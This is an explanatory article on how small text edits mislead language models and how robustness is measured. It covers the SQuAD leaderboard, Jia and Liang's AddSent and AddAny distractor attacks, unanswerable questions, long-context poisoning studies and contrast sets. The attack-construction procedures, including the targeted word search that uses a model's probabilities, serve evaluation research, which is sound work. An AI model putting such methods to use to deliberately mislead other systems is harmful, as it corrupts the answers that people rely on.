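# How small changes to a text mislead language models, and how robustness to them is measured

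## The 2018 reading test and the charge of brittleness

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Its builders usually rate it by the share of test questions it answers correctly, asking each question once, in one wording. Robustness is a separate property, which measures whether the answers stay correct after a small change to the text. The complaint that language models lack robustness reached newspaper readers in January 2018, when two companies announced that their programs had beaten people at reading.

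The companies were Microsoft and Alibaba, and the test was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. On Stanford University's public leaderboard, the entry from Microsoft Research Asia, dated 3 January 2018, scored 82.650 and Alibaba's, dated 5 January, scored 82.440. The human score is 82.304. Each score is the percentage of questions on which the answer exactly matched a reference answer, one that the test counts as correct (many papers call it a "gold answer"). Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, give the size of the test set as 9,533 questions, so Microsoft beat the human score by 33 questions and Alibaba by 13. According to Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), Alibaba still claimed to be first, saying that Microsoft's result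 became final a day after its own.

Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said the systems were "brittle, in that small changes to paragraphs result in very bad behavior". Drew Harwell reported the remark in the Washington Post on 16 January 2018, in an article headed *AI models beat humans at reading comprehension*. AceReader's *Artificial Intelligence and Reading Comprehension* cites the article, and the newspaper Valley News reprinted it.

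Etzioni cited no figures or experiments in the article, but he knew the systems at first hand. His own institute had a SQuAD entry from November 2017 that scored 81.003, a little over a point below the human score. Harwell added that gibberish a person would easily ignore often led the programs to a wrong answer. Jia and Liang (2017) had published similar evidence six months earlier in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, where scores fell after they added distracting sentences to SQuAD paragraphs.

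### What the test asks for and how it is scored

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built the *SQuAD* dataset from 536 articles drawn at random from the 10,000 most prominent in the English Wikipedia. They cut the articles into paragraphs and paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to write up to five questions on each paragraph. The workers highlighted each answer in the paragraph, so every answer is a span, an unbroken run of words from the text. The researchers urged workers to put questions in their own words and disabled copying and pasting on the web page to discourage them from reusing the text. The dataset contains 107,785 questions with answers.

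One SQuAD paragraph describes precipitation as a product of condensed water vapour "that falls under gravity". The answer to the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the single word "gravity". A reader has to find the right clause and recognise that "under" indicates a cause, which takes some skill, but much less than explaining the weather. Luo Si, the chief scientist for language processing at Alibaba's research unit, said that machines could now answer questions such as "what causes rain" with high accuracy. On SQuAD, the paragraph supplied the explanation, and the machine only had to mark the words that answered the question.

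The test has two scores, exact match and F1. Rajpurkar and colleagues mention a case that shows the difference, in which one person marked "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". Suppose the longer phrase is the only reference answer and a system returns the shorter one. Exact match gives it 0, because the two strings differ. F1 measures the overlap in words. The scoring program first drops punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", which leaves two words in the system's answer and four in the reference. Both of the system's words occur in the reference, so its precision is 2/2, or 1. It has found two of the four reference words, so its recall is 2/4, or 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

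F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67

Most questions in the test set have several reference answers. The program compares the system's answer with each of them, keeps the best result, and averages these results over all questions.

The systems that beat the human score in January 2018 did so only on exact match. On F1, humans scored 91.221, Microsoft's system 88.493 and Alibaba's 88.607. People's answers matched a reference exactly slightly less often than the programs' answers did, but overlapped with it more, which suggests that when people's answers didn't match, they tended to be off by a word or two. The first leaderboard entry to pass the human F1 score was another Microsoft system, dated 26 September 2018. Google's BERT followed nine days later with 93.160.

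### The human score

The human scores come from crowdworkers' answers, not from a separate test of good readers. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two more answers to each test question from other crowdworkers, then treated the second answer as a test-taker's and the rest as references. This method gave 77.0 exact match and 86.8 F1 on the first version of the dataset. The leaderboard's human scores of 82.304 and 91.221 are for version 1.1, for which the team had removed malformed answers and tidied the spacing.

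A score of this kind measures how far crowdworkers agree on where an answer begins and ends. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) found that when asked about the home of the Scottish Parliament, one person answered "Edinburgh" and two others "Scottish Parliament building". All three had read the paragraph correctly, but their differing answers lowered the human score. Full Fact also calculated that the workers had a recommended 24 seconds per question and earned about six cents for it. It quoted Yoav Goldberg, a specialist in language processing at Bar Ilan University, who said the human evaluation was meant to check the quality of the dataset, never to measure people's abilities. The scoring also put humans at a disadvantage, because a system could match any of the reference answers, while the human answer was taken out of that pool and so had one fewer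 to match.

Two of the dataset's creators came to agree with the critics. In *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang wrote that the earlier method used a single person's answer to each question and so probably underestimated human accuracy. Two years later, Miller and colleagues made a better estimate by taking the test themselves. Each of them first answered 500 practice questions and compared the results with the reference answers to learn how much detail a SQuAD answer usually includes. They then answered about a thousand questions from the public part of the dataset and scored 95.1 F1. The systems of January 2018 were more than six points behind.

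Miller and colleagues also wrote a new set of questions on Wikipedia paragraphs outside the original dataset and ran more than a hundred leaderboard systems on it. The scores were close to the old ones, so years of competition on the same test had not inflated them much. On questions of the same kind about other texts, the systems lost an average of 3.8 F1 points with New York Times articles, 14.0 with Reddit posts and 17.4 with Amazon product reviews. Human readers lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 on the same three sources. These losses support an objection in Harwell's article, that the test used only clean Wikipedia text. They don't settle Etzioni's charge, which concerned changes to a paragraph, because Miller and colleagues replaced the paragraphs altogether.

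### The systems of 2018 and the models of today

A neural language model is a network of adjustable numbers that a computer tunes on a large amount of text until the network predicts missing or following words well. Few SQuAD systems of January 2018 contained a full model of this kind. Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* explains that builders before 2018 mostly started from word embeddings, dictionary-like lists that record associations between words as numbers, and the network had to learn everything about sentences from the task itself. The resulting program could only mark a span in a paragraph. BERT, introduced in October 2018, had already learned from billions of words, and its users then trained it further for a single task. A general model of 2026 writes its answers freely and takes instructions in ordinary language, so a small change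 to the text can cause errors in more places.

### Two kinds of edit and two ways to fail

"Small changes to paragraphs" can mean two quite different things. An edit, in the sense needed here, is any small change to the text a model receives, whether in the passage, the question or the instructions. Papers often call it a perturbation. After a meaning-preserving edit the right answer is the same as before. After a meaning-changing edit the right answer is different. Take this invented paragraph:

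> The ferry Marigold entered service in 1911. Ada Lund was its captain until 1920, when Peter Roe took over for thirty years.

The question is "Who was captain of the Marigold in 1915?" and the answer is Ada Lund. Suppose the second sentence is reordered to read "Until 1920, when Peter Roe took over for thirty years, its captain was Ada Lund." The facts are unchanged, so Ada Lund is still the right answer. A system that switches to Peter Roe shows oversensitivity, which means changing its answer after an edit that doesn't change the correct one.

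Changing 1920 to 1912 in the original alters only two digits, but it means that Lund had left by 1915, so the right answer is now Peter Roe. A system that still answers Ada Lund shows undersensitivity, which means it fails to detect a difference in meaning. Jia and Liang call this overstability. They point out that it is a particular danger with language, because changing one word can change what a sentence means, while slight noise in a photograph doesn't change what it shows.

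Both edits are valid, meaning that careful human readers would agree with the answer assigned to the new text. Validity is easy to see in a paragraph written as an example, but much harder to guarantee when a program makes thousands of edits to real text. If an edit is invalid, a model can be marked wrong because of an error in the test.

A common explanation for both failures is that a system has learned a shortcut, a superficial cue that predicts the right answer in a dataset without requiring the ability the dataset is meant to test. SQuAD encouraged shortcuts because every question had its answer somewhere in the paragraph. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang wrote that a system therefore needed only to pick the span that seemed most related to the question, without checking that the text supported the answer.

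Quanta Magazine describes a test in which a model has to choose which of two unstated assumptions would support an argument. BERT scored 77 out of 100, close to an untrained person's 80. In 2019, two researchers at Taiwan's National Cheng Kung University found that just choosing the assumption with the word "not" in it gave the right answer 61% of the time. After they removed such patterns from the data, BERT scored 53, about what guessing would give.

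### Why one test cannot settle the charge

Three crude procedures for the ferry question show how little an ordinary score reveals about brittleness. All three get the original right.

| Procedure | Original (Lund) | Sentence reordered (still Lund) | Date changed (now Roe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the last name before the word "captain" | Lund, right | Roe, wrong | Lund, wrong |
| Take the name nearest to the word "captain" | Lund, right | Lund, right | Lund, wrong |
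| Compare the dates, and assume that the person named first served first | Lund, right | Roe, wrong | Roe, right |

The second procedure ignores dates but would still pass a test made only of reordered sentences. The third fails when someone rearranges a sentence but would pass a test made only of changed dates. The first would fail both tests because of the same shortcut.

Trained systems can also fail both ways, overreacting to some edits and ignoring others. Amazon's *How to make AI better at reading comprehension* reports that a reading model's score fell by almost 7 F1 points when researchers added filler words that didn't change a question's meaning, as in "When did William really invade England?" When they negated the questions, the model gave the same answer as before in 94% of cases. Either test alone would have revealed only one of these failures.

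Etzioni's phrase "very bad behavior" covers both failures, changing an answer needlessly and failing to change one when necessary, because he did not say whether the small changes alter the meaning. He also did not say how many paragraphs must go wrong, or by how much, before a system counts as brittle. Researchers must decide these points before they can test the charge, and they have decided them differently. Jia and Liang added text that did not change the right answer, while Etzioni's own institute, in the "contrast sets" of 2020, made small edits that usually did.

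## Adding a distracting sentence to the paragraph

One SQuAD paragraph, about Super Bowl 50, mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. BiDAF Ensemble, a strong reading system from 2017, correctly named Elway when asked which quarterback was 38 in that game. Jia and Liang then added a sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The system changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

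The added sentence is about a different game and gives a shirt number, not an age. But it resembles the question because both mention a quarterback, a number in the high thirties and a Bowl with Roman numerals. Jia and Liang's experiment tested sixteen published systems on 1,000 SQuAD questions and provided the first quantitative evidence for the claim that such systems are brittle.

The idea came from image recognition, where researchers add faint noise to photographs. The direct equivalent for text would be to reword the paragraph, but Jia and Liang judged automatic paraphrasing too unreliable to guarantee that the reference answer stayed correct. They instead added a sentence and left the original words in place, so the answer holds as long as the new sentence doesn't contradict it. They put the sentence at the end of the paragraph because readers expect the first sentence to introduce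 the topic, and a sentence added in the middle can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

Jia and Liang diagnose undersensitivity in a system that switches its answer to Jeff Dean, though it may seem oversensitive because the added sentence leaves the right answer unchanged. They make that sentence by altering the meaning of the question, so they don't treat their edit as one that preserves meaning. A system that takes a statement about Champ Bowl XXXIV as an answer to a question about Super Bowl XXXIII has missed the alteration.

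### How AddSent builds a sentence

The main procedure, AddSent, has four steps. The paper's own example starts from the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the question so that the paragraph no longer answers it. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary, and replaces names and numbers with the nearest word in a set of word embeddings. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If the program finds nothing to change, it leaves the example as it was.
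2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. The researchers had defined 26 types and written a fake answer for each. The real answer here is a proper noun of no more specific type, for which the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. About 50 handwritten grammar rules turn the changed question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
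4. Five crowdworkers separately correct the statement's grammar. Three others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the right answer. Up to five sentences survive, and sometimes none.

AddSent then tries each approved sentence on the system being tested and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A simpler variant, AddOneSent, adds one of the approved sentences at random, without running the system.

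AddAny adds a sequence of words that doesn't have to be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and goes through them one at a time. In each position, it tries twenty other common words and every word of the question, and keeps whichever word lowers the system's expected score the most. The result is gibberish full of words from the question. The search can take thousands of queries for a single example, and it requires the probabilities that the system assigns to possible answers, which not every system provides.

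### Adversarial accuracy

Jia and Liang call any such editing procedure an adversary, and they score a system by its adversarial accuracy:

Adv(f) = (1/|D|) × Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f)

Here f is the system and D is the test set, whose examples each consist of a paragraph p, a question q and a reference answer a. The adversary A edits each example, v is the F1 score of the system's answer to the edited example, and the sum runs over the whole test set. Without A, the formula would give the ordinary average score. A takes f as an input because AddSent and AddAny tailor their edits to the system, although AddOneSent does not.

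The number is meaningful only if the edited example is close to the original and valid, meaning that a person would still accept the reference answer. The paper never defines "close" exactly, but it does check validity. Among 100 of BiDAF Ensemble's failures under AddSent, the researchers found one added sentence that could count as a real answer, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven others had small grammatical mistakes. Errors in the test therefore explain very little of the fall in scores.

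| Average F1 | Original | AddSent | AddOneSent | AddAny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen systems | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 | not run |
| The four systems studied most closely | 75.7 | 31.3 | 43.4 | 6.7 |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 | not run |

The AddOneSent averages are calculated from the paper's score for each system. The researchers developed their adversaries using four systems, the single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and Match-LSTM, and tested the other twelve only afterwards, so the drop in scores across all sixteen is not specific to the systems used in development.

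### Why people's scores fell too

Most of the 13.1 points that people lost under AddSent come from the scoring, not from the added sentences misleading them. AddSent counts only the worst result among up to five versions of a question, and different groups of crowdworkers answered the different versions. If each reader slips on 8% of questions by chance and five readers answer the same unedited question, the probability that at least one gets it wrong is 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%. Real slips cluster on hard questions, and many questions had fewer than five versions, so the actual effect was smaller.

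A 2017 reading system gives the same answer every time it sees the same text. Five tries at an unedited question would cost it nothing, and any loss under AddSent must come from the added sentences. The worst of several tries therefore penalises people for ordinary carelessness and these systems only for being misled. (Many current models choose their words partly at random, so they share the human disadvantage.)

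AddOneSent makes the fairer comparison between people and systems because it tries only one added sentence per question. People's scores fell by 3.4 points, while the sixteen systems' scores fell by 28.8 points on average. Under AddSent, the four main systems took their answer from the added sentence in 96.6% of their failures, compared with 27.3% for people.

### Which answers survived

Jia and Liang looked for what the questions that models still answered correctly after AddSent had in common. For BiDAF Ensemble, 41.5% of these questions shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of the questions it no longer answered correctly. They were also more likely to be short, with 32.7% having eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of the questions it no longer answered correctly.

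Word matching would produce both patterns. If the paragraph already repeats the question's wording, a distractor can't match the question much more closely. Step 1 may change only one word of a long question, leaving all the others in the distractor, but the same change to a short question can remove most of the resemblance. The system also made mistakes that no attentive reader would make. When the added sentence said that Tanzania was curbing corruption, the system answered the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?" with "corruption".

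A further test shows how much each adversary's result depends on tailoring the added text to a particular system. BiDAF Ensemble scored 34.2 on AddSent sentences chosen to mislead it and between 37 and 40 on sentences chosen to mislead the other three systems, so all of the systems shared the weakness. On AddAny's word strings, it scored 2.7 when the search had targeted it, but between 46 and 61 when the search had targeted another system. The AddAny average of 6.7 therefore shows what a determined attacker with access to a system's probabilities could do, but is a much weaker guide to how the system would cope with untargeted gibberish.

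### Training on the distractors

An obvious way to make a system resist distractors is to train it on them. Jia and Liang ran the first three steps of AddSent on the whole training set, leaving out the crowdworkers because of the cost. They then trained a single BiDAF network from scratch on the original and edited examples. It scored 70.4 under AddSent, compared with 34.8 for the network trained only on the original examples. On unedited questions, its score was 75.1, down from 75.8.

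They then altered the adversary slightly, using different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean", and putting the distracting sentence at the start of the paragraph. The retrained network scored 39.2 on this version, and a network trained without distractors scored 34.3, so nearly all of the improvement had vanished. The researchers suggest that the retrained network had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. Because they changed the position and the names together, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. Either would be another shortcut that worked on the training examples, just as word matching worked on the original SQuAD. A high score on the distractors used in training is therefore poor evidence that a system reads any better, and a fair test needs distractors of a kind not used in training.

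Later attempts at the same remedy seldom include that test. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) used ELECTRA-base, a pretrained model of roughly BERT's size. Before training on distractors, the model scored 85.46 exact match on SQuAD and 68.90 on AddSent, a much smaller gap than in 2017. After training on a mixture of the two, it scored 89.97 and 88.43. However, the model may have trained on its own test questions, because the mixture contained 10,570 SQuAD examples, exactly the size of the public development set on which the paper measured the result.

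*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a much larger language model, describes a similar gain. The model's developers asked it factual questions with and without documents that did not contain the answer. The irrelevant documents lowered scores by 30–40% in relative terms, and training on examples with irrelevant text cut the drop to 10%. The model had to ignore the documents and answer from memory, a fixed habit that is easier to learn than picking the right sentence from a paragraph.

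### Questions without an answer

Step 1 of AddSent also produces a question that the paragraph can't answer, such as "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" A careful reader would say that the paragraph doesn't contain the answer. Training on the original SQuAD didn't teach systems to do this, because every question in it had an answer in its paragraph. In 2018 Rajpurkar and colleagues addressed this by adding 53,775 unanswerable questions to the dataset and releasing the result as SQuAD 2.0.

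Each new question the crowdworkers wrote had to be relevant to the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, and also mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the treaty's name. A system that looks for the name of a law near the right words will return the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

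The best system tested scored 66.3 F1, compared with 89.5 for people and 48.9 for a program that declined to answer every question. The same system design had scored 85.8 on the original SQuAD, only 5.4 points below the human score. For both people and computers, about half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answers that the question writers had in mind. Some errors came from the dataset itself, because 7 of 100 supposedly unanswerable questions turned out to have an answer.

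Rajpurkar and colleagues also generated unanswerable questions automatically, using AddSent's word swaps. Systems trained on these questions soon learned to spot them, and the best scored 89.6. The same model design scored only 67.6 on the development set when trained and tested on questions written by people. The handwritten questions used negation, impossible conditions and many other devices, so no single trick could detect them all. This variety made them a better test than the automatic swaps, and probably better training material too.

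Much larger models still had difficulty declining to answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 leading models of the time on 20 datasets that included questions with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones, and additional training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average.

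### Distractors and recent models

*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest recent counterpart of AddOneSent. It pairs each of 959 multiple-choice questions with a correct statement and two misleading ones. For a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, one misleading statement truthfully gives the wage for 2016, and the other falsely gives the 2016 figure as the wage for 2015. The researchers tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and counted only the questions that a model had answered correctly without any text.

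| Share of answers that switched to the suggested wrong one | Misleading statement alone | Together with the correct statement |
|---|---|---|
| True, but about another entity, time or place | 29.3% | 0.9% |
| False | 75.4% | 21.0% |

The 0.9% is best compared with AddOneSent, because the right answer was always in the text in both tests. The systems of 2017 lost nearly 29 points on AddOneSent, whereas the distractor hardly affected these fairly small models. Their task was easier, though, because they read only two short statements, chose from five options and could already answer the question. Jia and Liang's distracting sentences were also usually both false and about something else, a combination that Wang and colleagues did not test.

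The 21.0% measures something different, because a false statement about the right year contradicts the correct one. Such an edit would fail the 2017 validity condition, and a reader with only the two statements could not tell which to believe. Models chose the false figure in 38.1% of cases when the false statement came first, but in only 3.9% when the correct statement came first.

Random gibberish now has little effect on average scores. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put made-up words totalling about 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in front of questions from four tests of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any test. Results on individual questions varied more, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out. The experiment differs from AddAny, which searched for the most damaging words and placed them in a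 reading passage.

Recent models have more trouble when the text is longer and the question requires several facts. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) found that GPT-4 was affected by passages supporting a wrong chain of reasoning that differs from the right one only in small details. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested 2025 models on MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one passage. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3 without distractors and 37.4 with the related but unhelpful passages that come with the dataset. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell from 85.0 to 64.3, and DeepSeek-R1 from 80.0 to 67.2. The scoring was lenient because a model got credit if any one of several attempts was right, the reverse of AddSent's rule.

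Extra length can lower accuracy by itself. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports losses even when the added text was blank space. But length explains little of Gemini's fall, because random documents only brought its score down to 85.0. Most of the fall came from the distractors' resemblance to the question, as it had in 2017. Lee and colleagues had no human control like Jia and Liang's. They relied on a language model to filter distractors, so it is unknown how many points a careful person would lose on the same passages.

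The effect of training depended on the method. With related distractors present, the small model Qwen3-4B averaged 24.6 across the study's eleven tests. Training it to imitate good answers to questions with distractors lowered the average to 16.7. A method that also rewarded the model for identifying the useful information raised the average to 33.4, but the model's score on MuSiQue rose only from 17.5 to 20.5.

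*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) separates the number of distractors from their quality. It gave another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, questions with a mix of easy and hard distractor passages. In a text of about 4,000 tokens, raising the share of hard passages from none to 80% lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0%. In a text of 128,000 tokens, the same change lowered it from 87.0% to 62.5%, and more than half of that loss came with the first tenth of hard passages.

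Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, offer a simple mathematical account of why numbers matter. Suppose a model ranks passages by apparent relevance, and any one distractor has probability p of ranking too low to divert it. If the N distractors are independent, the probability that none diverts the model is pᴺ, and accuracy can be at most

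a₀ + (1 − a₀) × pᴺ

where a₀ is the accuracy the model could reach without the evidence. With p = 0.99, one distractor is almost harmless, but a hundred leave only a 37% chance that none succeeds. Real passages are not independent and a real model doesn't rank them in a single step, so the formula can't predict an actual score. It does explain how a model that ignores one added sentence almost every time can still fail often on a long document full of them.

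## The Allen Institute's tests with small edits that change the answer

Two years after Etzioni called reading systems brittle, Matt Gardner, also of the Allen Institute, led a team of 26 researchers from there and several universities that published a method for measuring the problem. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the people who build a dataset should also edit some of its test examples by hand, making small changes that usually alter the right answer. A system could pass Jia and Liang's test by ignoring the added sentence, but to pass this one it has to change its answer when the edit changes the right one.

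### Gaps that training and test data share

The method responds to a flaw in how datasets are built. The standard example is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a large collection of sentence pairs. Crowdworkers read the caption of a photograph and wrote three sentences: one that must be true if the caption is (an entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that can't be true (a contradiction). A system receives the caption and one of these sentences and must classify the sentence as one of the three kinds.

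Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that workers writing quickly fell into habits. They often contradicted a caption by writing that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. They also wrote about cats, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. As a result, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in SNLI's entailments, although they could. For example, "A cat is asleep on a chair" entails "There is a cat on a chair". Gardner and colleagues call a missing combination of this kind a systematic gap.

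A program can exploit such gaps without reading the caption. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences alone, and it chose the right label for 67.0% of the test set. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. Three leading systems read the captions as well, and the best of them scored 93.4% on the examples this classifier got right but 72.7% on those it got wrong.

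An ordinary test doesn't reveal the problem because researchers usually shuffle all their examples and hold some back at random for the test. The same people wrote both portions with the same habits, so "cat" signals a contradiction in the test just as it does in training. Adding more examples written the same way repeats the problem. Deleting the giveaway examples can create a new one. If every contradiction containing "no" were removed, the word would start to signal the other two labels.

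Sentences written by language models have patterns of their own. According to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers also do well on model-written data without the caption. Those trained on one language model's sentences do better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, so the models seem to share some of these patterns.

### Contrast sets and contrast consistency

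Nobody can fill every gap in a dataset, so Gardner and colleagues instead examine the immediate surroundings of individual test examples. A decision boundary is normally the line between inputs with one right answer and inputs with another. They use the term slightly differently, for the inputs together with their right answers. The local decision boundary around a test example x is

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

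Here x′ is a text close to x, and y′ is its reference answer. The function d measures how different two texts are, and ε is the greatest difference allowed. The local decision boundary consists of every text very similar to the original, each with its reference answer. A contrast set C(x) is any sample from these texts, usually chosen so that y′ differs from the original answer y. The researchers never specify d, and leave it to experts to judge what counts as a small change.

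Contrast consistency is a verdict of pass or fail on each set:

consistent(x) = 1 if ŷ(x′) = y′ for every (x′, y′) in C(x), and 0 otherwise

where ŷ(x′) is the model's answer to x′. The published score is the percentage of sets that a model passes. The original example counts as a member of its set, and there is no partial credit.

One reading passage shows how this works. It comes from DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic on Wikipedia paragraphs. In the original, the Spanish take back Bahia and Breda from the Dutch in the spring of 1625 and repulse the English at Cadiz in the autumn. If the question is which came first, the recapture of Bahia or the defence of Cadiz, the answer is Bahia. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, reprint the edited version, in which the last sentence begins "In winter the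 year earlier they had repulsed the English". The right answer is now Cadiz. (The edited passage contradicts history, which can matter for a model that remembers the real dates.)

DROP answers receive an F1 score, and a model passes a set only if every answer in it scores above 0.8. Suppose a system always chooses the event the passage mentions first. It answers Bahia both times, so it gets half the questions right but fails the set. The same system would do well on such questions in the ordinary test, because DROP's questions about the order of events typically follow the order of the paragraph.

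Some edits deliberately leave the answer unchanged. In MATRES, a dataset about the order of events in news stories, one sentence describes an officer following a normal career "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". One edit moves that clause to the front of the sentence, which doesn't affect the order of events. Another replaces "once" with "before", which reverses the order. A set with both edits tests for both oversensitivity and undersensitivity.

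### How researchers made the sets, and what they found

Gardner and colleagues edited examples from ten existing datasets, covering reading, film reviews, debates, pairs of photographs and grammar. They knew the datasets well and had created most of them. An edit usually took one to three minutes, so a thousand examples took 17 to 50 hours. They preferred experts to crowdworkers because experts know which ability a dataset is supposed to test. They rejected automatic editing because a program that can reliably edit an example so that its correct answer changes must usually be able to do the task already.

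The researchers also made their edits without looking at any model's answers, unlike in the AddSent procedure, because using those answers would have biased the edits towards one model's particular mistakes. A typical edit to a film review turns a viewer who was "extremely tolerant" and felt sick by the end into one who was "extremely amused" and felt happy. The rest of the review, including a remark that the newspaper had disliked the film, stays the same.

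For each dataset, the researchers chose one of the best models of the time and trained it on the original training data. All ten models scored lower on the edited examples, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. The table gives five of the results, with human scores where they exist.

| Dataset and task | Model, original | Model, edited | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, reading with numbers and dates | 79.9 | 54.2 | not tested | not tested |
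| IMDb, judging whether a film review is favourable | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM, judging whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref, working out whom or what a passage refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES, applying a stated cause and effect to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

The researchers measured human scores to rule out the possibility that models did worse on the edited examples because those were harder or contained more mistakes. They tested one another on at least 100 original examples per dataset and an edited version of each, and nobody answered examples they had written. On three datasets, people scored at most 3 points lower on the edited examples, a far smaller drop than the models had.

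The Quoref result is less clear, because people lost 6.8 points there and the model lost 15.1. Some of the edits make a question harder by adding a step, such as asking for the name of a person's father instead of the person's own name. Chance may also have contributed, since there were only about a hundred questions. So only some of the model's loss is good evidence that it relied on shortcuts.

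DROP had the largest fall in score of the ten datasets, and no human scores for comparison. Its editors also added reasoning steps to some questions, so the edited questions may have been harder. But the extra steps can't account for most of the fall, because in a sample of 100 edited questions, the model did best on those with an added step (67.5 F1) and worst on those with reordered events (47.3 F1).

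### What consistency adds to accuracy

The consistency scores of 39.0 for DROP, 77.8 for IMDb and 17.3 for a grammar test look much worse than the accuracy scores. However, a model passes a set only if it gets every example in it right, so its consistency will be lower than its accuracy even if its mistakes fall at random. If a model gets a share p of the original examples and a share q of the edited ones right, and its errors are independent, its expected consistency with k edits per set is p × qᵏ.

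The table applies this formula to published scores. The DROP figure is rough because its sets vary in size, averaging about one and a half edits, and its scores are F1 averages.

| Dataset | Reported consistency | Consistency if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM | 78.8 | 77.4 |
| IMDb | 77.8 | 79.0 |
| DROP | 39.0 | about 31 |
| ROPES | 17.6 | 15.5 |
| MC-TACO, how long or how often things usually happen | 8.0 | 5.3 |
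| English dependency parsing | 17.3 | 29.8 |

On most of these datasets, the reported consistency is close to or somewhat above what random errors would give. DROP's consistency of 39.0 mostly reflects the fall in score from 79.9 on the original questions to 54.2 on the edited ones. Consistency above the random figure does not show that a model understands the edits, because some passages are easier than others, and that alone makes right answers occur together.

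Dependency parsing is the exception. A parser works out which word each other word in a sentence depends on. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" describes the talks, but in the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. There were 150 such pairs. Converted to counts, the percentages show that the parser was right on 97 originals and 69 edited sentences, but on both sentences in only 26 pairs. It therefore got exactly one sentence right in 114 pairs and neither in 10.

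A parser that ignored everything after the preposition would get nearly the same results. If it always attached "with" to "talks", it would get exactly one sentence right in every pair. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser is "almost always unable" to change its choice according to the content of the phrase. The 26 successes make that slightly too strong, but the conclusion is otherwise sound, and reaching it required testing the sentences in pairs.

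The IMDb results show a weaker version of the same pattern. The model was wrong on 6.2% of original reviews and 15.8% of edited ones. These add up to 22.0%, almost exactly the share of pairs it failed, so it hardly ever got both reviews in a pair wrong. That would be expected if the unchanged words sometimes determined its answer. But this is weak evidence, because random errors would have made both reviews wrong in only about five of the 488 pairs.

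Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, turned this kind of comparison into a score. Take n pairs, and a model that gives a right answers out of 2n. If every way of distributing those right answers is equally likely, the probability that exactly c pairs are right throughout is

P(c | a) = (n choose c) × (n − c choose a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c) / (2n choose a)

The first term is the number of ways to choose the c fully correct pairs, and the next is the number of ways to choose the pairs with one right answer. The power of two accounts for which answer in each of those pairs is right. Relative consistency is the probability that a consistency score would be no higher than the model's own. It is nearly zero for the parser and between 95% and 98% for PERSPECTRUM, ROPES and MC-TACO. ROPES and the parser therefore differ widely in relative consistency, although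 their ordinary consistency is almost the same.

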